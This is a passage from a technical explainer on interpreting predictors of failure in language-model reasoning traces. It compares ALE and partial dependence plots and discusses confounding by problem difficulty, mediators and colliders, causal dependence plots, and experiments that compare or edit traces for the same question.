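Here z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on are the edges of the bins, n_k is the number of traces in bin k, k(v) is the bin that contains v, and c is a constant. For word count, the calculation has five steps:

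1. Divide the range of word counts into bins, usually with about the same number of traces in each. The lowest edge is just below the shortest trace, and each bin includes its upper edge but not its lower one.
2. For each trace in a bin, run the predictor twice, once with the word count set to the upper edge and once with it set to the lower edge. All other features keep their recorded values. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
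3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. Starting from the left, add up the averages. The running total at each edge is the height of the uncentred curve.
5. Subtract the average height over all traces, so that the curve has a mean of zero.

If the predictor is smooth, this approaches an integral as the bins narrow. The integrand at each word count z is the predictor's average slope among traces of that length, E[∂f/∂x_j | x_j = z], and the integral runs from the shortest length up to v.

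ALE compares each trace with a slightly altered copy of itself, which the conditional average curve does not do. The trace and its copy have the same diversity, so the contribution of diversity cancels if the predictor is additive. In Apley's simulations with nearly equal features, the ALE curves were close to the correct line and parabola, including in all 50 repetitions with neural networks.

ALE also needs fewer predictions, because it evaluates each trace only twice regardless of the number of bins. For 640 traces, that is 1,280 predictions, compared with 12,800 for a PDP with 20 values. On census data from 30,162 people, Apley's ALE curves for income took about 9 seconds each and the PDPs about 9 minutes. The two plots were nearly identical there, so switching to ALE doesn't always change the conclusion.

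### ALE for the four traces

With bin edges at the four observed word counts, each bin contains one trace. The table shows the difference from step 2 for each predictor.

| Bin (words) | Trace in bin | Additive | Length-only | Diversity-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1,000 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 to 6,000 | C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
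| Total rise | | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

For the additive predictor, the running total is 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.3. Its mean is 0.15, so the centred curve is −0.15 for the two short traces and +0.15 for the two long ones. For the length-only predictor, the curve is −0.3 for the short traces and +0.3 for the long ones. For the diversity-only predictor, it is zero everywhere.

These rises match those of the PDPs. ALE describes each predictor correctly with much less extrapolation, but it doesn't show which of the three is right about failed reasoning. The whole difference comes from one artificial trace, the copy of C shortened to 2,000 words with its diversity still at 0.25. The additive predictor gives it 0.5, the length-only predictor 0.2 and the diversity-only predictor 0.8. Nobody has observed such a trace, so we don't know which prediction is best.

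With more traces, ALE could use narrower bins and make smaller changes to each trace. That helps when features are correlated, because some real traces will lie close to the altered copies. It doesn't help when one feature is defined in terms of others. For example, a tree with a depth of 8 and 10 nodes has a depth per node of 0.8. If the node count changes to 11 while the other two values stay the same, the features describe an impossible tree, because the ratio should be 0.73. ALE makes each such error smaller than a PDP would, then adds the results together.

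### Objections to ALE

Interactions make ALE curves harder to interpret. The interaction predictor from the first section returns 0.8 if a trace is both long and repetitive and 0.2 otherwise. Its PDP for word count rises by 0.3, but its ALE curve rises by 0.6 because trace C, the only trace in the bin containing the 4,000-word threshold, is repetitive.

The ALE result depends on the bins. With all four traces in one bin, the average difference is 0.3. If each bin included its lower edge instead of its upper one, trace B would be in the bin that contains the threshold, and the curve would be flat because B is not repetitive. The choice of bins matters much less when each bin holds many traces. But each part of an ALE curve is still computed from different traces, so the total rise may not match the change for any single trace lengthened across the whole range. For example, lengthening trace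 A from 1,000 to 8,000 words leaves this predictor's output at 0.2.

Apley discusses a simpler case, the predictor x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The PDP for x₁ is flat at zero. The ALE curve is the parabola ρ(x₁² − 1)/2, because the average slope at x₁ = z is ρz. (Apley's paper omits the division by 2.) The conditional average, after centring, is ρ(x₁² − 1), so the ALE curve is halfway between the conditional average and the PDP.

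Apley considers it unclear whether the flat line or the parabola is the better summary, and calls the debate largely academic because nobody should interpret single-feature curves alone when there is a strong interaction. But Molnar and colleagues note that ALE has drawn criticism for producing unintuitive plots even for simple linear models with interactions. Xin and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Grömping, who considered the PDP conceptually sounder than ALE. The PDP for x₁x₂ is simple to interpret because it shows the average response when every case receives the same x₁.

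Drawing both curves for trace features takes little compute. If they agree, the result probably isn't due to extrapolation over long distances. If they differ, the cause could be extrapolation or an interaction, and ICE curves can help to tell which. Even when the curves agree, the predictor may be relying on the wrong feature, as the three predictors show.

Molnar and colleagues also describe a method that divides the data into groups within which the feature depends little on the others, and interprets each group separately. Grouping the four traces by diversity gives one group with 1,000 to 2,000 words and another with 6,000 to 8,000. If the curves stop at the ends of these ranges, they are flat in both groups for every predictor. The plot is incomplete, but the gap between 2,000 and 6,000 words, which includes the 4,000-word threshold, shows where there are no data.

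### Changing related features together

Importance scores that shuffle word counts among traces create the same unrealistic combinations as a PDP. A conditional score avoids them by shuffling only among traces that are similar in other respects. But if character count is also a feature, traces with similar character counts have similar word counts, so shuffling either feature changes almost nothing and both appear unimportant.

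Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this understatement as serious as extrapolation. They propose a score that adds up small local changes along many paths through the data and measures how much the resulting curves vary. In their tests, its rankings resembled those of the usual scores when correlations were mild and were more reliable when correlations were strong. A simpler option is to shuffle related features as a group, such as all those that measure a trace's size. Molnar and colleagues recommend such group scores, but a score doesn't show whether larger traces have a higher or lower predicted risk.

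Brenning (2021), in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*, draws curves for combinations of features without changing the predictor. The analyst defines a new variable, such as the average of several related features, varies it, and converts each result back to the original features before running the predictor. The new variable often comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of features that capture most of their variation.

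Brenning tested the method on a random forest that recognized rock glaciers (masses of debris and ice that creep downhill) at 1,000 locations in the Chilean Andes. Of its 46 features, 40 described the texture of satellite images, and most of these were very strongly correlated with at least one other. Two components captured 72 per cent of the variation in the 40 features. The first was roughly their average, and higher values went with a higher predicted chance of a rock glacier. Both components ranked near the top in importance, although the individual texture features had low scores.

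Brenning also describes a single-feature version, which moves the other features along with the chosen one according to their correlations but keeps each case's own deviation from the general trend. In the four traces, diversity falls by about 0.041 for each additional thousand words. Lengthening trace A from 1,000 to 6,000 words therefore lowers its diversity from 0.50 to just under 0.30, which makes it much more like the real long traces.

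On this path, the average prediction is 0.2 at 2,000 words and 0.8 at 6,000 for the additive, length-only, diversity-only and interaction predictors. They disagree only between 4,000 and about 5,900 words, where there are no recorded traces. The rise of 0.6 therefore doesn't depend on which predictor the researchers trained. But it reflects length and diversity together, so labelling the horizontal axis only "word count" would be misleading, since even the diversity-only predictor has a steep curve on this path.

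Linear paths work less well for features connected by definition. If depth, nodes and depth per node all move along a straight line, depth per node generally stops equaling depth divided by nodes. Changing the underlying quantities and recalculating everything else works better. For example, an analyst could double the number of nodes at the same depth, then recompute the depth per node and the branching factor. Brenning's framework allows curved paths like this, though the case study used only linear ones.

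Researchers who train their own predictor can also remove redundant features first. Brenning is wary of changing the features just to make a model easier to interpret, because this can reduce accuracy. In the rock glacier study, however, accuracy fell only from 0.801 to 0.791 when the components replaced the original features. The loss of accuracy is probably small for trace features too, since Fang and colleagues' forests mostly stopped improving at 10 to 20 features. A shorter list with one measure of size, one of vocabulary and a few of tree shape would avoid most of the impossible combinations. The curve for the remaining measure of size would still reflect the size measures that were removed, so it couldn't show whether words, segments or nodes matter most.

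### Features that help without being related to failure

A PDP can slope steeply for a feature that has no relationship with failure. Such a feature, called a suppressor variable, helps a predictor by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which one feature is the signal plus a disturbance and the other is the disturbance alone. The second feature can't predict anything by itself, but subtracting it from the first recovers the signal perfectly.

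Quoted code could play this role in reasoning traces. Suppose the risk of failure depends only on how many words of reasoning the model writes, and the available features are total words and quoted words. Traces have 1,000 or 3,000 words of reasoning and 500 or 2,500 words of quoted code, with all four combinations equally common. The chance of failure is 0.4 for the shorter reasoning and 0.6 for the longer. A predictor can get this exactly right with

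f = 0.3 + 0.1 × (total words − quoted words) / 1,000

With total words averaging 3,500, the PDP for quoted words falls from 0.6 at 500 to 0.4 at 2,500, although the actual failure rate is 0.5 at both amounts of quoted code. The curve falls because it keeps total words fixed, so every additional quoted word replaces a word of reasoning. A reader could mistake this for evidence that quoting more code protects against failure.

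ALE gives the same slope as the PDP because this predictor is additive. Both methods describe the predictor correctly, and extrapolation is not the problem. The conditional average is flat at 0.5, which correctly shows that quoted code alone does not help predict failure. Wilming and colleagues derive the same contrast for a more general case with normally distributed noise. In that case, the PDP for the suppressor has a slope whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, while the conditional average is zero everywhere.

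Wilming and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. This definition is useful to someone looking for warning signs in traces. An engineer deciding which features to keep needs a different one, because this predictor would be less accurate without the quoted words. In Wilming and colleagues' example, the suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the feature that contains the signal.

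Plotting the conditional average, or simply the failure rate in bins, next to each PDP would reveal such cases. For example, if the PDP for Fang and colleagues' code density fell while the failure rate stayed flat, the forest would probably be using code density to adjust some other feature.

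## Does a rising curve show that the feature causes failure?

Fang and colleagues describe some of their curves in causal terms, writing that fragmented reasoning trees "increase failure risk" and that code analysis on CRUXEval "drives correctness". If fragmentation does cause failure, getting a model to write less fragmented traces should help it solve more problems. But hard problems could lead to both fragmented traces and wrong answers, and the curves could then look the same even if fragmentation itself had no effect.

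Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, distinguishes explaining a machine from explaining the real world. The machine here is the failure predictor, whose output depends only on its inputs. No hidden variable can confound the effect of changing an input, so a PDP correctly shows how the predicted risk responds.

Using the plot to explain the world means finding out whether the language model's answer would have been different if the trace had been longer. The most important assumption is no unmeasured confounding, which means that among traces that match on the other features, word count is unrelated to anything else that affects the answer. This holds automatically for the predictor's output, as Zhao notes, but it may not hold for the language model's answer. Traces of every length must also occur with every combination of the other features,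 a condition called overlap. Otherwise the PDP relies on extrapolation.

Zhao illustrates the difference with a boy who notices that the television forecast has been right about rain for five days. The boy asks whether the weatherman is Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of *Journey to the West*, who can get the Dragon King to make it rain. The forecast predicts the rain well, but changing the forecast would not change the weather.

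### The back-door criterion

Zhao and Hastie point out that the PDP has the same formula as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, which Pearl published in 1993 as a way to calculate causal effects without an experiment:

E[Y | do(X_j = v)] = ∫ E[Y | X_j = v, X_C = x_C] dP(x_C)

Y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the left-hand side is the failure rate that would result from setting feature j to v in every trace. X_C is the set of variables the researcher adjusts for. The formula takes the failure rate among traces with the value v and a given x_C, then averages it over the values of x_C in all the traces. A PDP does the same calculation with all the other features as X_C, if the predictor returns the true failure rates.

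Zhao and Hastie give three requirements for a causal reading: a predictor that is close to the true relationship, enough knowledge of the subject to draw a causal diagram, and a suitable plot, such as a PDP with its ICE curves. The diagram has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Pearl's formula is valid if the diagram satisfies the back-door criterion, which has two conditions:

1. No adjusted variable is a descendant of the feature, meaning something that the feature influences directly or through other variables.
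2. The adjusted variables block every back-door path from the feature to the outcome. A path can follow arrows in either direction, and a back-door path begins with an arrow into the feature.

If difficulty influences both length and failure, there is a back-door path length ← difficulty → failure, and adjusting for difficulty blocks it. A collider is a variable with two arrows of a path pointing into it. It blocks the path by default, but adjusting for it or one of its descendants can open the path.

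In several of Zhao and Hastie's examples, the feature of interest comes last in the causal order, which satisfies the first condition. They plot house prices in 506 suburbs of Boston against air pollution, and assume that pollution doesn't influence any of the other predictors, such as crime or the number of rooms. The PDPs change little until pollution reaches a fairly high level, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie say that their causal assumptions are subjective judgements, and leave open whether the drop is causal.

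Trace features have no such order. Each new segment also makes the trace longer and adds to its tree, so when a PDP varies one feature and holds the other 53 fixed, the varied feature almost certainly affects some of those 53.

The Fortran feature in R1's CodeLingua forest is different because the researchers choose the target language before the model writes anything, so the trace features are descendants of that choice. Zhao and Hastie treat a car's country of origin the same way. Nothing else in their data influences it, so a plain comparison of fuel economy by country shows its total effect. For R1, the total effect of translating Java to Fortran rather than C is the gap between the two success rates, assuming that the two sets of Java programs are equally hard. The PDP for the Fortran feature excludes any part of this gap that comes from changes in the trace, such as the model writing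 more or planning differently.

### When difficulty drives both length and failure

Suppose a model fails on 10 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, regardless of how long its traces are. A researcher gives it 500 problems of each kind. It writes short traces for 80 per cent of the easy problems and 20 per cent of the hard ones.

| | Short traces | Long traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
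| Easy problems | 40 of 400 fail | 10 of 100 fail |
| Hard problems | 60 of 100 fail | 240 of 400 fail |
| All problems | 100 of 500 fail (20%) | 250 of 500 fail (50%) |

A predictor that uses only length returns 0.2 for short traces and 0.5 for long ones, so its PDP rises by 0.3. This predictor is perfectly calibrated and would help a program select which answers to check, but shortening the long traces would not prevent any failures.

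If difficulty is included as a second feature, an accurate predictor predicts a failure probability of 0.1 for every easy problem and 0.6 for every hard one. Half the problems are easy, so the PDP for length is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35 for both short and long traces. The curve is flat, which is correct because length does not affect failure in this example.

Even a fairly accurate measure of difficulty can leave most of the false effect in place. Suppose the researcher's difficulty labels are right for 80 per cent of easy problems and 80 per cent of hard ones, regardless of trace length. The PDP for length then rises from 0.24 to 0.46, so nearly three quarters of the false effect remains. A problem with an "easy" label but a long trace is as likely to be hard as easy, so length still provides a lot of information about difficulty.

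Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, found evidence of such confounding in real traces. Longer traces from Qwen3-4B tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.252), and they attribute this to longer traces coming disproportionately from harder attempts. The correlation falls to about zero when they compare traces that follow the same plan.

The results in *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) resemble the worked example for easy questions, where accuracy is high at nearly every length, and for the hardest ones, where it is low at every length. This is partly because length can make little difference when a model almost always or almost never solves a question. On questions the model solves only some of the time, accuracy is highest when a trace is about as long as the average correct trace for that question, or slightly shorter, and declines when the trace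 is much shorter or longer. Difficulty may therefore explain much of a rising length curve, but probably not all of it.

Readers can easily overlook question difficulty when a causal explanation fits. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory of mind, or reasoning about what other people believe. Errors clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex of three benchmarks. The paper takes this as strong support for its hypothesis that slow thinking makes reasoning collapse on complex tasks. But the same pattern would appear if hard questions produced both long responses and errors.

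Difficulty can also confound features based on labels. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), steps that generate hypotheses or organise information take up a larger share of the trace on harder mathematics problems. A rising PDP for either kind of step could therefore reflect difficulty.

*Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that trace length follows problem difficulty to some extent, but only on problems close to a model's training data. On problems with a different structure, the two were unrelated. For researchers with no measure of difficulty, the failure rate of other models on the same problem is probably a better substitute than trace length.

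### When the plot holds a consequence fixed

Backtracking usually makes a trace longer. If length is one of the other features, a PDP for backtracking therefore holds a descendant of backtracking fixed, and the back-door criterion fails. Suppose each backtrack adds 400 words on average and the true risk of failure, which the predictor has learned exactly, is

f = 0.20 − 0.01 × backtracks + 0.05 × words / 1,000

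The PDP for backtracking falls by 0.10 between 2 and 12 backtracks. But ten more backtracks also add 4,000 words, which raise the risk of failure by 0.20. A model that backtracked ten more times would therefore fail 10 percentage points more often.

Length is a mediator here, meaning that backtracking has part of its effect through length. The total effect of the ten backtracks is +0.10, but the direct effect, which excludes the part through length, is −0.10. The direct effect matters to someone who can make a model backtrack more without making its trace longer. Someone who only encourages backtracking should expect something closer to the total effect.

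Zhao and Hastie found a similar reversal in the Boston data. House prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres, probably because districts near the centres have other disadvantages, such as more crime. The ICE curves, which hold those disadvantages fixed, fall with distance. Buyers seem willing to pay more to live near an employment centre when districts are otherwise the same, although the effect is substantial only very close to one.

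Dassen's *PDP and Causal Interpretation* used simulations to compare the PDPs of random forests with the true effects of interventions. When a feature affected the outcome only through a mediator, the true curve rose. The PDP should have been flat, but it sloped downwards in four of the nine combinations of sample size and noise. When the feature also had a direct effect, the PDPs rose, but much less than the true curve. When a measured confounder replaced the mediator, the PDPs matched the true curve fairly well except at the extremes.

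The same two correlated features can give a correct or a misleading PDP, depending on which one influences the other. Accuracy on held-out traces does not show which case applies.

Adding more features does not always help. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) warns that adjusting for the wrong variables can open new spurious paths. Suppose that half the problems are hard, and that the model backtracks a lot on half of the hard problems and half of the easy ones. Suppose also that backtracking has no effect on failure, and that a trace is long if the problem is hard, the model backtracks a lot, or both. Length is then a collider between backtracking and difficulty, because both affect it.

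Long traces with little backtracking all come from hard problems, so 60 per cent of them fail. Only half of the long traces with a lot of backtracking come from hard problems, so 35 per cent fail. A predictor that uses both length and backtracking will therefore make backtracking look protective. A predictor that leaves out length will give a failure rate of 35 per cent at either level of backtracking, which correctly suggests that backtracking has no effect. Including difficulty as a feature would also correct the error.

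### Early mistakes

A mistake near the start of a trace can cause both backtracking and a wrong answer. The wrong answer cannot cause the backtracking, because it comes later. Suppose 100 of 400 traces contain an early mistake, which usually makes the model backtrack. Backtracking sometimes repairs the mistake.

| | With backtracking | Without backtracking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early mistake | 48 of 80 fail (60%) | 18 of 20 fail (90%) |
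| No early mistake | 3 of 30 fail (10%) | 27 of 270 fail (10%) |
| All traces | 51 of 110 fail (46%) | 45 of 290 fail (16%) |

Among traces with an early mistake, backtracking reduces the failure rate from 90 to 60 per cent. But traces with backtracking fail about three times as often overall, because most of them contain an early mistake. If the predictor had a feature for early mistakes, its PDP would fall from 0.30 without backtracking to 0.225 with it. Without that feature, the curve rises from 0.16 to 0.46, which might lead an engineer to suppress backtracking even though it helps repair mistakes.

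Dassen illustrates a similar error with a model that predicts temperature from ice-cream consumption. Its PDP rises, but eating more ice cream doesn't make the weather warmer. Backtracking and hedging may likewise be symptoms of a trace that has already gone wrong. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* reports predicting failure on GSM8K almost as well from the first 300 tokens as from the full trace. Many failures may therefore be likely before the model writes most of the words, segments and backtracks that a predictor counts.

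### Token limits

Sometimes a feature is related to the outcome because of a rule in the surrounding system. Zhao and Hastie describe a program that learned from medical records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was because the existing policy was to admit these patients directly to intensive care, where they received better treatment. The pattern was real, but using it to decide who needs less care would have been dangerous.

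A token limit can have a similar effect on a curve for length. When a trace reaches the limit without an answer, its length literally causes the failure. With a higher limit, a trace that was still making progress might succeed, but one that kept repeating the same sentence wouldn't, even if both had the same word count. If the limit is 10,000 words, the PDP may rise steeply near 10,000, and raising the limit to 20,000 may move or remove the steep part.

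### What would it mean to add eight backtracks?

Suppose the PDP for backtracking rises between four and twelve backtracks. Even with every confounder measured, it would be unclear what the curve predicts, because there are many ways to add eight backtracks to a trace. Someone could insert "wait" eight times and change nothing else, make the model question eight correct steps, or have it find and repair eight real mistakes. The predictor receives the number 12 in each case, but the effects on the answer could be very different.

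The count also depends on how backtracking is defined. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found backtracking in nearly every trace under their loosest definition and in few under their strictest. The count also leaves out when backtracking starts. Under an intermediate definition, the first backtrack in traces for AIME 2024 problems typically came after about 2,000 words when the answer was right and about 3,000 when it was wrong.

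Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, distinguish a model's low-level inputs, such as pixels or words, from the high-level features people use to describe them. The failure predictor receives the backtrack count directly, so overwriting that number is a well-defined change. The language model, however, produces its answer from the words of the question and the trace, so the number of backtracks can affect the answer only through those words.

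Sani and colleagues follow the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that X helps explain Y if some intervention on X changes the distribution of Y. Backtracking could easily meet this standard, since some ways of adding eight backtracks would probably change the answers. But an engineer also needs to know which ways change them, and the backtrack count doesn't contain that information.

They also point out that a list of high-level features is seldom complete, so unmeasured confounding is a constant risk. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on images of bars, circles and triangles so that its output depended only on horizontal and vertical bars. Triangles appeared more often in images with horizontal bars. They then left horizontal bars out of the list of features, so triangles were associated with the output even though they had no effect on it.

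Sani and colleagues analysed these data with FCI, an algorithm that tests which features remain associated after accounting for others and finds the causal diagrams that fit those associations. It correctly attributed the association between triangles and the output to an unrecorded common cause, and identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the output. In principle, researchers could run FCI on trace features and whether the answers were correct. They would first have to remove features that are exact functions of others, such as depth per node, because these cause problems for most such algorithms. With few failures in the data, FCI might be unable to rule out confounding for any feature.

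Research on the causal effects of text defines "effect" more precisely. *Text-Transport* (2023) estimates the "natural" effect of an attribute, which includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it. For example, optimistic texts usually also express positive emotion. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) instead estimates the effect of the attribute alone, by holding the distribution of the rest of the text fixed. A PDP is closer to the isolated effect, because it uses the same values of the other features at every point. However, the isolated effect requires that the attribute could be present or absent whatever the rest of the text contains. Trace features often don't meet this requirement. A 50-word trace, for example, is too short to contain twelve serious changes of course.

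Where the change happens also matters. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) distinguishes telling writers to be polite from changing how polite a reader perceives a text to be. A language model both writes its trace and uses it to produce the answer. A prompt that discourages backtracking changes how the model writes, and perhaps many other features of the trace. Deleting the backtracks from a finished trace and then having the model answer changes only the text it uses. There is no reason to expect these two changes to have the same effect. When Fang and colleagues have a model retry CRUXEval problems, they prompt it to reason concisely, simulate in few steps and avoid redundant backtracking, which could change at least three features at once.

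### Causal dependence plots

Loftus and colleagues developed causal dependence plots for cases where changing one feature also changes others. The analyst chooses a causal model of the features and then proceeds as follows:

1. For each trace, calculate how far its features differ from the values that the causal model predicts.
2. Set the chosen feature to a new value.
3. Recalculate all the features that it influences, keeping the trace's own differences from step 1.
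4. Run the predictor on the result.
5. Repeat this for each trace and each value on the horizontal axis, and average the predictions at each value.

The result is a total dependence plot. For example, suppose the predictor is the formula above, and in the causal model each backtrack adds 400 words to a base of 2,000. A trace with 2 backtracks and 3,300 words is 500 words longer than the causal model predicts, and its predicted risk is 0.345. With 12 backtracks and the same extra 500 words, it would have 2,000 + 4,800 + 500 = 7,300 words and a predicted risk of 0.445. Its ICE curve keeps the length at 3,300 words, so the predicted risk falls to 0.245.

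Unlike a correlation, a causal model specifies the direction of an effect. In this one, more backtracks make a trace longer, but making a trace longer doesn't add backtracks. The total dependence plot for length therefore keeps each trace's backtrack count unchanged as length varies, which makes it identical to the PDP for length. Brenning's method, which moves correlated features together, would change the backtrack count too.

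Loftus and colleagues also define a natural direct dependence plot, which changes the chosen feature and then resets everything it influences to the recorded values. They prove that this plot is always identical to a PDP with its ICE curves, because changing one feature and resetting the others gives the same inputs as overwriting one column of the table. A PDP therefore always has a causal meaning, since it shows the feature's direct effect on the predictor's output.

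This doesn't conflict with Zhao and Hastie's stricter requirements, because those requirements concern the real outcome. Loftus and colleagues' result applies only to the predictor's output, which they call its most important limitation. If the feature influences none of the other features, its direct and total effects are the same. If the other features also block every back-door path and the predictor is accurate, the PDP shows the effect on real failures as well.

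In one of their simulations, parental income P raises school funding F, which raises graduates' salaries S:

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

Raising P from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the average salary by 4.5 units in total, but lowers it by 2 units if funding stays fixed. The PDP of a random forest trained on these data rose, although the true direct effect is negative. In real data on proteins in human cells, the PDP, ALE and SHAP plots for one protein all showed the prediction falling, while the total dependence plot showed it rising.

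To plot a feature, the analyst needs to know what that feature influences and how, but doesn't need a complete causal model. The model can include known formulas, such as the one for depth per node. When several causal diagrams are plausible, Loftus and colleagues draw the range of curves they produce. A wrong diagram can still give a misleading plot.

Data on the features cannot always show which causal diagram is right. In an example from Zhao, two features are each +1 or −1 at random, and the predictor returns the second. Changing the first has no effect on the prediction if the two are generated separately, but always reverses it if the second is the product of the first and a hidden random sign. The features are statistically independent in both cases, so no amount of data on them could distinguish the two.

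A causal dependence plot can also show the effect of a variable that the predictor doesn't use. In the difficulty example, the predictor that uses only length returns 0.2 for short traces and 0.5 for long ones. Since 20 per cent of easy problems and 80 per cent of hard ones have long traces, the average prediction rises from 0.26 for easy problems to 0.44 for hard ones. The actual failure rate rises from 0.10 to 0.60. But the total dependence plot for length rises from 0.2 to 0.5 for this predictor, even if the diagram correctly shows difficulty as a cause of length. This is because the diagram affects only the inputs, not the predictor.

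## What happened when traces for the same question were compared or changed?

Difficulty is hard to measure, but researchers can hold it constant by having a model answer the same question several times. The traces differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. In a same-question comparison, the question's difficulty cannot explain any difference between the failed and successful traces. Fang and colleagues collected only one trace per program, so they could not make this comparison for their curves. Other researchers have made it, and some have also edited traces or changed how long a model reasons.

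### Sixteen traces per question

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, compared traces from ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Qwen models. Each model made 16 attempts at each of 300 competition problems from the HARP mathematics dataset and the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond, producing 4,800 mathematics traces and about 3,200 science traces.

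They concentrated on three features. Length is the number of characters. The review ratio is the share of characters in passages that check, restate or undo earlier work without moving the solution forward. Llama 4 Maverick labelled these passages and agreed with human labels about 90 per cent of the time. The failed-step fraction comes from a graph of the trace, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew with one node per step:

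failed-step fraction = failed steps / all steps

A step counts as failed if it belongs to an attempt that the model abandoned. If a trace has 20 steps and five belong to abandoned attempts, its failed-step fraction is 0.25. Claude did not see the right answer, and the label does not depend on it, so a trace can have a failed-step fraction of zero and still end in a wrong answer if the model never abandons a wrong approach.

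To remove differences between questions, Feng and colleagues subtracted each question's averages. Write m for a feature's value in trace t of question q, and y for the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The same-question correlation is then

corr(m_qt − m̄_q, y_qt − ȳ_q)

where the bars are averages over the 16 traces for question q. Suppose the traces for a hard question average 8,000 characters and 4 of the 16 are right. A right trace of 7,000 characters counts as 1,000 characters shorter than average and 0.75 above the average outcome. An easy question with short, mostly correct traces has no influence on these two numbers. Feng and colleagues left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because they contain no information about what separates the two outcomes.

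For most models, longer traces were less accurate than shorter ones for the same question, in both mathematics and science. More review also correlated with lower accuracy for most models, but in mathematics, Claude 3.7's traces with more review were more often right. A higher failed-step fraction correlated with lower accuracy for all ten models on both datasets. The correlations were most consistent on the harder mathematics problems. On easier ones they were mixed, and some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces or more review.

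So difficulty alone does not explain why long traces fail more often. But a correlation fits a straight line and cannot show a turning point like the one in *To Think or Not to Think*, where much shorter traces also did worse on some questions.

In mathematics, nearly all the models did better when the path from problem to answer had more steps, similar to the association between deep trees and success in the CodeLingua forests. The depth of the first failed step had little or no correlation with accuracy. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi did find that timing matters, but they measured when the model reconsidered something, which need not mean abandoning a whole branch.

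Comparing traces for the same question controls only for what the traces have in common. Feng and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, between 0.3 and 1.0 for nine of the ten models. If a high temperature makes a model ramble and become less accurate, long traces will fail more often even if their length does no harm. Comparing only traces with the same temperature would remove this possibility. A bad first idea is harder to control for, because two traces for the same question can start with different ideas, and the first idea can affect both the rest of the trace and the answer.

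### Choosing among 64 answers

After reporting the correlations, Feng and colleagues ran two tests they call causal. In the first, each model answered every question 64 times, and a program kept the answer whose trace had the lowest failed-step fraction. For comparison, the program also picked answers by shortest trace, by lowest review ratio (highest for Claude 3.7) and at random.

Choosing traces by failed-step fraction raised accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME by roughly 5 to 13 per cent over a random choice, and produced significant gains for every model on GPQA-Diamond. Choosing by length or review ratio helped most models less, and choosing the shortest trace did not help gpt-oss-120B on the AIME.

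With 30 problems, gains of this size mean about two to four more correct answers. The error bars come from resampling the 64 candidates for each problem, so they don't include the uncertainty from having so few problems. The result is more convincing because it appears across the models and also on GPQA-Diamond.

On another set of HARP problems, choosing Qwen's shortest trace, or the one with the least review, reduced its accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen had trained on these problems. But a model that remembers an answer should often be right even in a short trace, so it seems at least as likely that the shortest traces had missing or broken reasoning text.

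Choosing among finished traces tests only whether a feature predicts correct answers. Suppose a model starts with a sound approach in 32 of its 64 attempts, and gets 90 per cent of those right and 10 per cent of the rest. Suppose the sound attempts also have the lowest failed-step fractions, but failed branches do no harm. Choosing the trace with the lowest fraction would then give a correct answer 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random choice, even though deleting the failed branches would not improve any answers.

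Feng and colleagues argue that they intervened on the rule that picks the answer. Their result shows that the rule improves accuracy, which is useful to anyone who can run 64 attempts. But every trace stayed as the model wrote it, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a trace had fewer failed branches.

### Deleting failed branches

The second test did change traces. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong HARP traces by R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120B, and located the first and the last failed branch in each. They then had the model continue from three different starting texts:

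1. the original trace up to the end of the failed branch
2. the same trace cut off just before the failed branch
3. the shortened trace plus a brief summary of the failed branch

The model wrote eight continuations from each text, 11,520 in all, with no limit on their length. The table shows the percentage that reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
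| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, first failed branch | 20.89 | 29.42 | 28.14 |
| R1, last failed branch | 9.72 | 23.75 | 22.57 |
| gpt-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.05 | 36.41 | 29.51 |
| gpt-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.50 | 27.33 | 25.22 |

Removing a failed branch raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed branch biases the reasoning that follows, even after the model has backtracked.

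This is evidence about cause, since only the starting text differs between the columns. But removing a branch also shortens the text, removes any false statements in the branch, and removes the information that the approach failed. Replacing the branch with a summary separates some of these changes. For R1, the summary kept most of the gain from removal, so the branch's length or detail seems to cause most of the harm. For gpt-oss-120B's first failed branch, the summary kept only 1.5 of the 8.4 points. In that case, merely mentioning the failed idea may be harmful, or the inserted summary may itself have disturbed the model.

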